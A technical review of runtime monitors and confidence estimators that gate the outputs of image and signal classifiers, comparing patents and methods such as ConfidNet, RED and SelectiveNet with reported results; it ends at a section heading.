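The input can show that conditions are bad, as in the patent's example, where the monitor gives a low score because the image is too dark. *Method And System For Image Analysis*, a Siemens patent application by Ceccaldi, Cimen and colleagues (2020), also describes a second network that reads the input image and returns a confidence score for the first network's result.

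The output can show that the primary network has done badly even on a clear image. A map of drivable road may have no clear boundary between the road and everything else. When the network identifies an object, such as a traffic sign, it outputs a class probability vector, which lists the probability of each possible label. Suppose a network gives "truck" 60% in two images. In the first, "car" gets the remaining 40%, and in the second, eight other labels get 5% each. The confidence in "truck" is the same, but the first vector suggests a choice between two similar vehicles, while the second may mean that the object doesn't closely resemble any one class.

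This information can be useful even without a second network. In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) averaged the probability vectors of all correct training predictions for each label. They measured how far a new vector was from the average for its predicted label. The threshold for each label was the smallest distance at which they had seen a wrong prediction, and a person would handle anything at or beyond it. This rule lets through no errors on the data used to set it, but a single example determines each threshold, so a new error closer to the average would be accepted.

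Intermediate values can show how the primary network arrived at its output. Some may be close to a decision boundary, where a slightly different input would have changed the result. The patent's monitor can also take as input the primary network's confidence output, or a count of how often a particular neuron was active.

Simpler monitors compare these values with a record of normal ones. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) ran the training data through a trained network and stored the resulting patterns of active and inactive neurons. In use, their monitor raises a warning if the current pattern differs from every stored pattern in more than a set number of neurons. With a suitable limit, it flagged a significant share of the network's errors and few of its correct answers.

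Other designs train a network to interpret the intermediate values. In a Samsung patent application filed in 2021, Ok, Kim and colleagues feed a classifier's intermediate values into a "verification neural network". The monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) converts the values from each point it reads into 112 features. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence item by item, combines these features, and a final classifier judges the result. The process takes 15 milliseconds per image, including 13 to calculate the features. The monitor's parameters need only 5.2 megabytes of memory.

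Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has developed a similar design. *Confidence Networks for Providing Output Assurance on Spectrogram Classifiers* (Brogan, 2025) describes secondary models that predict a primary network's confidence from its internal activations. The primary networks identify properties of a signal from a spectrogram, an image of how its frequencies change over time. Brogan found that the distribution of values in the primary networks' "confidence maps" differed significantly between correct and incorrect classifications.

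That difference gives a monitor something to learn, but it does not show how well a gate would work. With enough examples, the difference between two distributions can be statistically significant even when they overlap too much for any threshold to separate them well.

Needing access to intermediate values also limits which networks a monitor can judge. A supplier may sell a network without revealing those values, and a monitor trained on one network's neurons will not work with another network whose neurons have different roles.

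### Why the monitor needs separate data

Hu and colleagues compare the primary network to a student and the monitor to a grader who must mark tests without an answer key. If the grader studies only the student's practice tests, both may learn the same approach and miss the same mistakes. The monitor should therefore learn from at least some examples the primary network has not seen.

A simpler statistical reason is that the primary network's training examples may leave the monitor few errors to learn from. Suppose a network is right on 99.9% of 50,000 training images but only 95% of new ones. The training images provide 50 errors, some of which may be mistakes in the labels. Another 50,000 new images would provide about 2,500 errors, much more like those the network will make in use.

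In the patent's method, engineers divide the labelled data into three sets. They train the primary network on set A and then stop adjusting it. They run it on set B and record its inputs, outputs and intermediate values, along with the actual error of each output. The monitor learns to predict that error from the other recorded values. Finally, engineers run both networks on set C, without adjusting either, to check the monitor's predictions.

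The patent suggests making A and B proportional to the sizes of the two networks, and C about 20% to 30% of A and B combined. With 125,000 images and a primary network four times as large as its monitor, A could have 80,000 images, B 20,000 and C 25,000. If the networks were the same size, A and B would have 50,000 each, so the primary network would learn from only 40% of the available data.

Engineers can enlarge set B by cropping, flipping or scaling its images. Four altered versions of each image, plus the original, give five times as many examples. These changes make no sense for a list of hidden values, so engineers alter the images and run the primary network on them to get new values.

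Claim 8, as printed, swaps the two networks and describes the primary network as the one trained on the results of running the primary network. The other claims and the detailed description have the correct order.

### Does separate data make a monitor objective?

Hu and colleagues argue that training the monitor on different data lets it examine the primary network in an "objective" way. This is reasonable if "objective" means only that the monitor learns from errors on unfamiliar examples. Different training data does not guarantee that the two networks have independent weaknesses.

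All three sets come from the same initial collection. If that collection has no snow, neither network learns about snow, and set C cannot expose the problem. If the labellers consistently marked wet pavement as road, the monitor learns to approve the same mistake. With video, neighbouring frames can also be split between A and B unless engineers keep each continuous stretch together, as Daftry's drone team did. The patent's claims require only that the data sets be different.

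The patent also states that its scores may be "significantly more accurate" than conventional ones, but it reports no measurements. US patent law does not require an inventor to show that an invention works better than existing methods, so the grant is not evidence for this statement.

Researchers at the chipmaker Infineon and the Technical University of Dresden measured a similar design. Scholz, Hauer and colleagues (2022), in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, trained classifiers on images of traffic signs and clothing. They held back 20% of the traffic-sign training data and 17% of the clothing data to train the monitors. Each monitor read only the image and learned to flag cases in which the primary network had given the correct label too low a probability. The researchers compared these monitors with simple thresholds on the primary networks' stated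 confidence:

| Images and gate | Coverage | Errors caught | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, monitor | 55% | 78% | 3.8% |
| Traffic signs, stated confidence of at least 80% | 85% | 76% | 2.7% |
| Clothing, monitor | 63% | 83% | 3.3% |
| Clothing, stated confidence of at least 90% | 71% | 84% | 2.7% |

The stated confidence did better overall. On traffic signs, it caught nearly as many errors as the monitor while withholding a third as many images. The monitor did especially badly on coats, which the clothing classifier often confused with pullovers. The monitor withheld 889 of the 1,000 test coats, and the classifier was wrong on 29% of the rest, compared with 26% of all the coats.

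The monitor did catch some errors that the primary network made with high confidence. A threshold on stated confidence misses all of these by definition. Scholz and colleagues consider such errors the most dangerous, because the rest of the system is likely to act on them. If a confident error does much more harm than other errors, the monitor could still be worth its false alarms.

*Increasing Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks via Accuracy Monitoring* (2020) provides similar evidence. Its 20 monitors, trained on 9,000 images from a public dataset, together separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the baseline methods.

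Neither result directly tests Apple's design, because the monitor tested on traffic signs and clothing could not receive the stated confidence, whereas Apple's could receive it together with the image and hidden values. With enough data, a monitor that receives the stated confidence should rank outputs at least as well as that confidence does. But the results suggest that separate training data alone is not enough to make a monitor better than the primary network's stated confidence.

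Separate data is not always necessary either. Monitors that only record normal patterns do not need examples of errors. *Outside the Box* (2019) describes one that records the internal values of correctly classified examples, typically from the primary network's own training data. Cogneaux's thesis at the University of Padua describes a second network that estimates a trained network's uncertainty without additional data. Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that holding data back from the primary network may make it less accurate.

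### Predicting an error or answering yes or no

A monitor can give a yes-or-no verdict or a number, as *Into the Unknown* (2020) notes. Apple's patent allows both. In its main training procedure, the monitor estimates the primary network's error as a number, and training reduces the difference between that estimate and the actual error. Other designs predict other quantities, such as the probability the primary network gives to the correct label. In each case, engineers can choose the threshold after training.

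The alternative is to choose the threshold first and train the monitor to classify each output as above or below it. Suppose engineers measure the error of a road map as the share of pixels it labels wrongly, and initially decide that the car may use maps with an error of up to 5%. They later want a limit of 2% for fast roads:

| Actual error of the map | Training label at a 5% limit | Correct decision at a 2% limit |
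|---|---|---|
| 1% | Use | Use |
| 4% | Use | Withhold |
| 8% | Withhold | Withhold |
| 20% | Withhold | Withhold |

If a monitor predicts the error accurately, it returns 1%, 4%, 8% and 20%, and engineers can adopt the new limit by changing one number in the gate. A monitor trained on the labels in the second column has learned to treat the first two maps alike, so engineers have to relabel the examples and retrain it to separate those maps reliably.

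Such a monitor usually returns a probability instead of a yes or no, and engineers can make the gate stricter by changing the probability at which it acts. But that probability still refers to the 5% limit. A perfect monitor would give the 1% map and the 4% map the same probability, because both are below the limit, so no gate setting could withhold one and pass the other. An imperfect monitor might give the 4% map a slightly worse score, but its training doesn't require this.

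Scholz and colleagues labelled an image unsafe if its logarithmic penalty, the one used in training, exceeded a fixed limit. They trained a separate monitor for each of three limits. When a classifier is wrong, it gives the correct label a probability below 50%, so the penalty is higher than about 0.693. A limit just below that value would therefore mark every error as unsafe, along with as few correct answers as possible.

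The monitor trained with a limit of 0.6 did not learn to separate safe and unsafe examples properly. Scholz and colleagues concluded that the limit had to be low enough to provide sufficient unsafe examples. For clothing they used 0.1, which marks an image as unsafe whenever the correct label has a probability below about 90%. This limit marked 3,153 of the 10,000 test images as unsafe, although the classifier was wrong on only 1,196. Even a perfect monitor would therefore have withheld nearly 2,000 correct answers.

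Classification still has an advantage when the threshold will not change. A monitor trained to predict the exact error may use much of its capacity to distinguish a 40% error from a 60% error, though the car should ignore both maps. Training with a fixed limit focuses the monitor on the distinction that affects the decision. But for a vehicle, being able to move the threshold is probably more useful, because the consequences of stopping vary.

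### ThinkSono's application

ThinkSono, a medical software company, has applied for a patent on a method that predicts a confidence value and compares it with a threshold. Its product guides health workers without ultrasound training as they scan a patient's leg for blood clots. AuntMinnie's *ThinkSono secures FDA clearance for DVT ultrasound guidance software* reported the product's US clearance and described a remote clinician, rather than a monitor network, grading the quality of the images.

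Prosecution Insights' *Method and System for Confidence Estimation of a Trained Deep Learning Model* reproduces the US examiner's decision, which sets out the main claim. The method observes a trained network's latent space, the internal representations it forms of its inputs, and builds a probabilistic model of that space. It uses this model to predict a confidence value for each input. The network may process only those inputs whose predicted confidence exceeds a set threshold.

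Apple's monitor judges an output that the primary network has already produced, whereas ThinkSono's gate filters inputs before the network processes them. Filtering inputs early could save computation, but only if the probabilistic model can score a new input without running the whole network. The claim does not specify how it would.

ThinkSono filed the US application in December 2021, with a priority date of June 2019 from an earlier British filing. The examiner issued a final rejection on 18 November 2025. One of the two main reasons was that the claims cover an abstract idea, because comparing a confidence value with a threshold is a calculation that a person could do with pen and paper. ThinkSono had argued that filtering inputs solves a technical problem. The examiner replied that a better decision about which inputs to filter improves the abstract idea, not the computer.

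The second reason was that *Probabilistic Face Embeddings*, an April 2019 paper, had already described the method. Its face-recognition system represents each image as a probability distribution in latent space and can reject images with low confidence. ThinkSono argued that a distribution for each image is different from a model of the latent space, but the examiner disagreed.

A final rejection may not end a US application, because the applicant can appeal or pay for further examination. The maximum six-month period for a reply ended on 18 May 2026. On 29 May, Prosecution Insights still listed the application's status as finally rejected, with no later step and no granted patent.

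## ConfidNet: learning the probability of the correct class

Apple's monitor predicts the size of the primary network's error. That suits a road map, which can be wrong on 4% or 20% of its pixels, but a classifier's label is either right or wrong. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière, Thome and colleagues introduced ConfidNet, a monitor for classifiers. It predicts the probability that the primary network gives to the correct label, which is a finer target than right or wrong. They published further tests in 2020. Some of them worked at valeo.ai, a research lab of the car-parts maker Valeo.

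### The true class probability

Suppose a classifier gives three labels the probabilities 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. It outputs the first label with a confidence of 0.55, which Corbière and colleagues call the maximum class probability. The true class probability is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, which is 0.40 if the second label is correct.

| Correct label | Stated confidence | True class probability | Classifier's answer |
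|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.55 | Right |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.40 | Wrong |
| Third | 0.55 | 0.05 | Wrong |

The true class probability equals the classifier's highest class probability when the classifier is right. When it is wrong, the true class probability is lower, and it is lowest for the worst mistakes. The penalty used to train classifiers is minus the logarithm of the true class probability, so each can be computed from the other.

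Calculating the true class probability requires the correct label, which a system in use does not have. ConfidNet therefore learns to estimate this probability from labelled examples.

### Two bounds and the gap between them

For a classifier with $K$ labels, two facts connect the true class probability to whether the answer is right.

If the true class probability is above $1/2$, the network's prediction is correct, because the other labels' probabilities sum to less than $1/2$ and so none of them can be the highest.

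If the classifier gives the correct class a probability below $1/K$, its answer is wrong. The $K$ probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least $1/K$ and must belong to another class, which the classifier outputs.

With $K$ labels, the answer can be right or wrong when the true class probability is between $1/K$ and $1/2$. With three labels, for example, a true class probability of 0.40 means a wrong answer if the other two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.05, but a right one if they are 0.35 and 0.25. The range between the limits disappears with two labels, because both limits are $1/2$, and runs from 0.01 to 0.5 with 100 labels.

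Corbière and colleagues found that the probability of the correct class overlapped very little between right and wrong answers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes. They suggest that overconfidence helps separate the two groups. A classifier that puts nearly all its probability on one label gives the correct label either nearly all of it or nearly none.

They also tried dividing the true class probability by the stated confidence. Every right answer then has a target of 1, and every wrong answer has a target below 1. In the example, the wrong answer's target is 0.40/0.55, about 0.73. This separates right answers from wrong ones but removes the differences among right answers. It worked slightly worse than the plain target on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on road scenes, where every pixel is a training example.

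The bounds hold for the true class probability, not for a monitor's estimate of it. Training with squared error pushes the estimate toward the average for images that the monitor cannot tell apart. Suppose that among such images, two thirds have a true class probability of 0.9 and the rest have 0. The best estimate for all of them is 0.6, which is above one half even though a third of the answers are wrong. So engineers still have to choose the gate's threshold by measuring errors on labelled data.

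### Building on the classifier's features

An image classifier has an encoder, which turns the image into a list of features, and final layers, which turn the features into probabilities. Corbière and colleagues train the classifier in the usual way and then freeze it, so that later training can't change its answers.

ConfidNet takes the features from just before the classifier's last layer. It passes them through five small layers, the last of which produces a number between 0 and 1. For each labelled image $i$, the frozen classifier supplies the true class probability $p_i^*$, and training adjusts ConfidNet's estimate $\hat c_i$ to reduce the average squared difference:

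$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat c_i - p_i^*\right)^2$$

An estimate of 0.70 for the image with a true class probability of 0.40 adds $0.30^2 = 0.09$ to the sum.

At this stage the monitor adds little computation, because it reuses the classifier's features. But the encoder learned those features to tell classes apart, and they may not be the best ones for spotting mistakes. In a second stage, Corbière and colleagues copy the encoder and train the copy together with ConfidNet, while the classifier keeps the original. They lower the learning rate and switch off dropout, a technique that disables random units during training, to keep the copy close to the original. The system then has to run two encoders, which roughly doubles the computation.

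In Corbière and colleagues' 2020 tests on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, ConfidNet's whole gain over the classifier's own confidence came from the second stage. ConfidNet scored 71.3% with the shared encoder, the same as the classifier's confidence, and 73.6% with the retrained copy. On handwritten digits, most of the gain came from the shared encoder.

### A shortage of errors to learn from

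Classifiers make few errors on their training images, which is one reason to train a monitor on separate data, as Apple's patent recommends. The CIFAR-100 classifier, for example, was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of held-out images.

Corbière and colleagues tested separate data by holding out 10% of the images for ConfidNet:

| Images and classifier | Stated confidence | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, held-out images |
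|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), one hidden layer | 47.3% | 59.7% | 38.2% |
| Digits (MNIST), convolutional | 36.1% | 45.5% | 31.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 46.2% | 48.6% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.4% | 53.7% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3% | 73.6% | 73.8% |

The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). AUPR is the average fraction of flagged predictions that are actually errors as the threshold is adjusted to catch more errors. A random ranking scores about the same as the classifier's error rate, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

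On both digit tests and on house numbers, the monitor trained on held-out images did worse than the classifier's stated confidence because the held-out set was too small to supply enough errors. If a classifier is right on 98% of all images, it makes about 1,080 errors on 54,000 training images but only 120 on 6,000 held-out images. For CIFAR-100, the held-out images had a much higher error rate, which made up for their smaller number. A larger held-out set would supply more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier.

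Corbière and colleagues therefore used the training images and relied on the target to make up for the shortage. Right answers with true class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60 have different targets, so the monitor can learn what a doubtful image looks like even when the classifier gets it right. A right-or-wrong target would give both images the same label. In the 2019 tests, training on the true class probability gave an AUPR of 49.9% on CIFAR-10, against 48.0% for right-or-wrong labels. The difference was 0.7 points on house numbers and 1.6 on road scenes.

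This helps, but it does not create more errors to learn from. Corbière and colleagues say that having too few errors in training is a limitation, and suggest producing more by distorting images aggressively.

### How much ConfidNet improved on stated confidence

Corbière and colleagues also compared ConfidNet with two established methods. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training, runs the classifier many times on each image, and averages the resulting probabilities. It treats an average spread widely across the classes as a sign of error. Trust Score compares the image's distance from the nearest training example of the predicted class with its distance from the nearest example of any other class.

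ConfidNet had the highest AUPR on all five tests in 2020. Trust Score came second on digits with the simpler classifier, at 52.1%, but was worst on both sets of photographs. Corbière and colleagues attribute its poor results on photographs to the large number of features, which makes distances less informative.

By ROC-AUC the gains over stated confidence were small:

| Images and classifier | Stated confidence | Monte Carlo dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
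|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| Digits, convolutional | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| House numbers | 92.9% | 92.8% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 90.7% | 87.9% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.9% | 86.7% | 84.4% | 87.2% |

A gate has to work at one threshold, so the share of errors it lets through at a given rate of false alarms is a more useful measure. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to withhold 5% of the right answers, a gate using ConfidNet still let 45% of the errors through to the rest of the system, down from 49% with stated confidence.

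Some of the reported gains are based on very few images. For the convolutional digit classifier, the 2019 paper reports that stated confidence missed 5.56% of errors and ConfidNet missed 3.33%. The classifier was wrong on only 90 of 10,000 test images, so these rates amount to five missed errors and three. The 2020 averages over five runs were 5.53% for stated confidence, 5.32% for ConfidNet and 5.03% for Monte Carlo dropout, the best of the three.

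Monte Carlo dropout also had a slightly lower selective risk on CIFAR-100, averaged over all levels of coverage: 10.1%, against 10.8% for ConfidNet and 11.3% for stated confidence. Corbière and colleagues claim that ConfidNet was better "in every setting", which is a little too strong, though ConfidNet did beat stated confidence throughout.

The test closest to driving used CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the classifier labels every pixel. ConfidNet raised the ROC-AUC from 84.4% to 85.0% and the AUPR from 48.5% to 50.5%.

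### RED: correcting the stated confidence

ConfidNet has to learn its whole score from the features, including what the stated confidence already gets right. In *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2022), Qiu and Miikkulainen instead kept the stated confidence and trained a model to correct it, a method they named RED (residual-based error detection).

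RED assigns each labelled example a target of 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The residual is this target minus the classifier's confidence. At a confidence of 0.55, the residual is −0.55 for a wrong answer and +0.45 for a right one. RED learns to predict the residual and adds its prediction to the classifier's confidence. If the classifier's confidence is 0.90 and RED predicts a residual of −0.30, the final score is 0.60.

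The prediction comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a value for a new example from the values of similar ones. RED counts two examples as similar if their inputs are alike and if the classifier gave them similar probabilities. The score is

$$\hat c + \mathbf{k}^\top (\mathbf{K} + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{r}$$

where $\hat c$ is the stated confidence and $\mathbf{r}$ lists the residuals of the training examples. The list $\mathbf{k}$ holds the new example's similarity to each of them, $\mathbf{K}$ holds their similarities to one another, and $\sigma^2$ allows for noise. For an example unlike anything in training, the values in $\mathbf{k}$ are close to zero, so the correction is too. RED then falls back on the stated confidence, whereas ConfidNet may return an arbitrary score.

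The Gaussian process also returns a variance, which is high when its training data contain few similar examples. The gate can use this variance as a second warning sign. When Qiu and Miikkulainen mixed images of house numbers into the CIFAR-10 photographs, the variance was somewhat better than the stated confidence at distinguishing the house numbers.

They compared eight methods on 125 public datasets, most of them tables of measurements rather than images. In error detection, RED's average rank was 1.4, compared with 2.9 for stated confidence, 3.9 for Trust Score and 6.1 for ConfidNet. RED was significantly better than stated confidence on 87 of 122 datasets and never significantly worse. Its advantage tended to be largest where the classifier made few errors, though RED needs at least one error to learn from.

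ConfidNet did much worse than the stated confidence it was meant to replace, and its results were generally worse on larger datasets and on those with more features. The comparison on photographs is less fair because every method received only the classifier's raw label scores, so ConfidNet could use neither its usual features nor a retrained encoder. Its precision on CIFAR-10, averaged over thresholds, was 45.8%, compared with 47.1% for stated confidence and 49.9% for RED.

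### More labels and larger image sets

ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images, is a harder test. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* (2021), Luo, Wong and colleagues trained monitors on it with ConfidNet's target and found that the monitors flagged none of the classifiers' wrong answers.

That result sounds worse than it is, because Luo and colleagues counted an answer as flagged only if its score was below $1/K$, which is 0.001 for 1,000 labels. Few estimates would be that low. The monitors' ROC-AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was between 56% and 66%, which is poor but better than chance. Luo and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the training data, in which a large majority of the answers were right. They replaced the squared error with a penalty that rises more steeply when the monitor scores a wrong answer too high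 than when it scores a right answer too low. This raised the ROC-AUC to between 64% and 74%.

A monitor may also need to know which label the classifier chose. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, monitored CLIP, a network that labels an image by finding the written description that matches it best. They measured the ROC-AUC of monitors with different inputs on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CC12M, a large collection of captioned images:

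| Source of the score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's stated confidence | 89.9% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| Monitor with image features only | 96.4% | 78.7% | 74.0% |
| Monitor with image features and chosen label | 97.9% | 88.8% | 88.9% |
| Monitor with image features, chosen label and all candidates | 98.3% | 89.5% | 95.2% |

ConfidNet and similar monitors that read only the image did about as well as the second row. They were much better than stated confidence with ten classes, but slightly worse with a thousand. The list of ImageNet classes is fixed, so a monitor could in principle work out the chosen label from the image features, but evidently it does not learn to do this well enough. On CC12M the candidate captions change from batch to batch, so a monitor cannot infer from the image features which captions CLIP had to choose from.

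Lafon and colleagues also found that right-or-wrong labels worked better than squared-error regression, by 2.6 points of ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on ImageNet, which reverses the 2019 result. The number of errors may explain the difference, because the extra detail in the true class probability matters most when mistakes are rare. CLIP had not been trained for these tasks and was right on only 63% of images on average across 13 datasets, so its monitor had plenty of mistakes to learn from.

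### Balancing right and wrong answers

A test on music separates the effect of the training target from that of the shortage of errors. In *TCP_α*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) monitored a classifier that assigns 30-second clips to one of 12 ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music. The classifier gave about eight correct answers for every error.

With ordinary training, a monitor with ConfidNet's target had an AUPR of 25.4%, about half the stated confidence's 50.6%. Singh and colleagues then repeated the errors so that each batch of 64 training clips contained 20 of them, and gave more weight to classes with few errors. With these changes and the same target, the AUPR rose to 83.1%.

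They also changed the target. Right answers get 1, as in the ratio that Corbière and colleagues tried. That ratio has a weakness when the classifier narrowly chooses the wrong label. If the correct label has 0.48 and the chosen one 0.50, the target is 0.96, almost the same as for a right answer. For wrong answers, Singh and colleagues enlarge the denominator:

$$\frac{p^*}{\hat p + p^* + \alpha}$$

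Here $p^*$ is the true class probability, $\hat p$ is the stated confidence, and $\alpha$ is a nonnegative number that the designer chooses. For a wrong answer, $\hat p$ is larger than $p^*$, so the denominator is more than twice the numerator and the target is below one half. The narrow mistake now gets a target of at most 0.49. With balanced batches, this target raised the AUPR from 83.1% to 96.0%.

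Singh and colleagues appear to have chosen $\alpha$ and the mix of each batch using the same test scores they report, which would inflate the result. But they kept both choices for a second task, detecting ornaments in singing, and the order was the same, with 43.3% for stated confidence, 76.6% for ConfidNet's target and 86.0% for the new target.

The trained monitor did not carry over to another collection of recordings with 11 of the same ragas, where its AUPR fell to 40.2%, against 60.4% for the stated confidence. Retraining it on 5% of the new collection's labelled training clips raised its AUPR to 97.9%. Clips from one recording resemble each other, so this gain would be less impressive if the same recording supplied both training and test clips.

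### Information that stated confidence lacks

Two broad benchmarks, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) and *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), found no method that consistently beat stated confidence. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) offer an explanation for this result in image classifiers.

The stated confidence reduces many features to one number. In one classifier with 768 features, there are 767 independent directions in which the features can change slightly with almost no effect on that number, so the features contain a lot of information that the stated confidence leaves out. But most feature-based scores measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which the stated confidence already reflects. Shin and Kim compared an image's features with those of the predicted class instead of those of all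 training images. This improved the ROC-AUC by 5.6 points when they used the feature score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with the stated confidence. This overlap may also be why ConfidNet with a shared encoder only matched the stated confidence on CIFAR-100.

Their own method, CANARY, needs no second network. It removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most and measures how unusual the remainder is for the predicted class. It then combines the result with the stated confidence using one adjustable weight. In 379 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images, CANARY's ROC-AUC equalled or exceeded that of stated confidence, and the largest loss was 0.02 points.

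The gains were also often small. Shin and Kim compared two versions of the same classifier, one of which had stated confidence that ranked errors less well. CANARY added 0.42 points of ROC-AUC to that version and 0.08 to the other. The same pattern held across different classifiers, so engineers can estimate how much CANARY will help by measuring how well a classifier's stated confidence ranks errors on ordinary validation images.

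## SelectiveNet and selective prediction

ConfidNet, RED and CANARY all judge an already trained classifier. SelectiveNet instead learns to do a task and to decline some inputs in a single training run. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) illustrates the possible advantage with an exam that has one question on each of ten topics and lets students choose any five to answer. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob studies all ten. Alice will probably get the higher grade, because she spends no time on topics she will skip. Similarly, a classifier that will decline a fifth of its inputs might do better on the rest if its training ignored that fifth.

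### A predictor and a selection function

Selective prediction describes every such system as a pair of functions. The predictor $f$ gives an answer for each input $x$, and the selection function $g$ is 1 if the system accepts that answer and 0 if it declines:

$$(f,g)(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x)=1 \\ \text{decline} & \text{if } g(x)=0 \end{cases}$$

When $f$ is a classifier, the pair is called a selective classifier. With $E$ for the average over all inputs, its coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ are

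$$\phi = E[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

A primary network $f$ with a monitor and gate that together form $g$ is one such pair. A single classifier with a threshold on its own stated confidence is another. The definition does not depend on where the score comes from, so researchers can compare all these designs on the same risk-coverage curve.

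One fixed classifier can be paired with different selection functions. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the example of two images, the first with class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and the second with 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. The first image ranks higher by largest probability, but the second ranks higher by the gap between the two largest probabilities, at 0.32 against 0.21. The predicted labels are the same under both scores, but a gate that can accept only one of the images will accept the first if it uses the largest probability and the second if it uses the gap.

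SelectiveNet trains its predictor and monitor together, so it can't be used to add a monitor to a finished network. The predictor is a new network with its own mistakes, and engineers have to test it from the beginning. In return, they may get a predictor that specializes in the inputs the system will accept.

### Three heads on one network

SelectiveNet has a shared body of layers that turns the input into features. Three small sets of final layers, called heads, take those features as input. The prediction head outputs the answer, and the selection head outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1. The auxiliary head learns the same task as the prediction head and is discarded after training.

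During training, the selection score $g_i$ of each example can take any value from 0 to 1 and serves as a weight. For $m$ examples with losses $\ell_i$ and a target coverage $c$, the selective part of the penalty is

$$\frac{\sum_i \ell_i\,g_i}{\sum_i g_i} + \lambda\,\max(0,\;c-\hat\phi)^2, \qquad \hat\phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i g_i$$

The first term is the average loss, weighted by the selection scores. Lowering the score of an example with a high loss reduces this term. The second term penalizes coverage below the target, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Geifman and El-Yaniv used $\lambda = 32$.

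Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 75%. Accepting all four gives a penalty of 0.6. Declining only the last image reduces the penalty to about 0.13 and meets the coverage target. Declining the third image as well reduces the average loss to 0.1, but coverage falls to 50% and the second term adds $32 \times 0.25^2 = 2$. Without that term, the network could reduce its penalty by accepting only the easiest image.

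Early in joint training, before the body has learned useful features, the selection head may settle on a poor choice of examples, and the predictor would then learn mostly from those. The auxiliary head prevents this because its loss counts every example equally, so the body keeps learning from all of them. The full training loss is the average of the selective loss and the auxiliary head's loss.

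After training, Geifman and El-Yaniv at first accepted every image with a selection score above 0.5. On new CIFAR-10 images, a network trained for 70% coverage accepted 77.3%, and one trained for 95% accepted 91.0%. Thresholds on the classifier's confidence missed their targets by more when set on the training images. With a 70% target, coverage was 60.2%, presumably because the classifier was less confident on new images.

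The remedy is to set the threshold on held-out images. For 70% coverage, engineers compute the scores of 5,000 such images and choose the value with 30% of the scores below it. They need no labels, because coverage does not depend on which answers are right. If $n$ images are a random sample of those in use, then with probability $1-\delta$ the true coverage is within

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

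of the target. With 5,000 images and a probability of 99%, that is 2.3 percentage points. The calculation controls how often the system declines, but not how often it is wrong when it accepts.

### SelectiveNet's results

Geifman and El-Yaniv compared SelectiveNet with a standard network of the same design, using thresholds on its stated confidence. These are the selective risks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cats and dogs:

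| Coverage | CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet | CIFAR-10, stated confidence | Cats and dogs, SelectiveNet | Cats and dogs, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.16% | 4.55% | 1.62% | 1.91% |
| 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% | 0.93% | 1.10% |
| 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% | 0.35% | 0.68% |

On house numbers, the two methods performed equally at 95% coverage, and SelectiveNet was slightly better at 80%, with a selective risk of 0.53% against 0.61%. The large relative gains at low coverage come from few images. At 80% coverage, the system accepts 4,000 of the 5,000 test photographs of cats and dogs, so halving the selective risk means about 14 errors instead of 27.

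Each SelectiveNet figure also comes from a network trained for that particular coverage, whereas the figures for stated confidence all come from one standard network. On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv also trained SelectiveNet for one coverage and then moved the threshold to reach another. Small changes did no harm; the network trained for 90% coverage had a selective risk of 1.35% at 85%, compared with 1.43% for the network trained for 85%. But at 70% coverage, the network trained for 90% had a selective risk of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the network trained for 70% and 0.42% for stated confidence. A vehicle that needs a much stricter threshold on fast roads might therefore need a second SelectiveNet.

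SelectiveNet is more clearly useful when the output is a number and there is no softmax probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv used it to predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. At 70% coverage, its mean squared error was 27.9, compared with 33.7 when they used Monte Carlo dropout to choose which predictions to accept. SelectiveNet needed one run of the network per prediction, while dropout needed 200. The paper's text reports an advantage in error of 27% to 30%, but the errors in its table give 7% to 17% for coverages of 50% to 80%.

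### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

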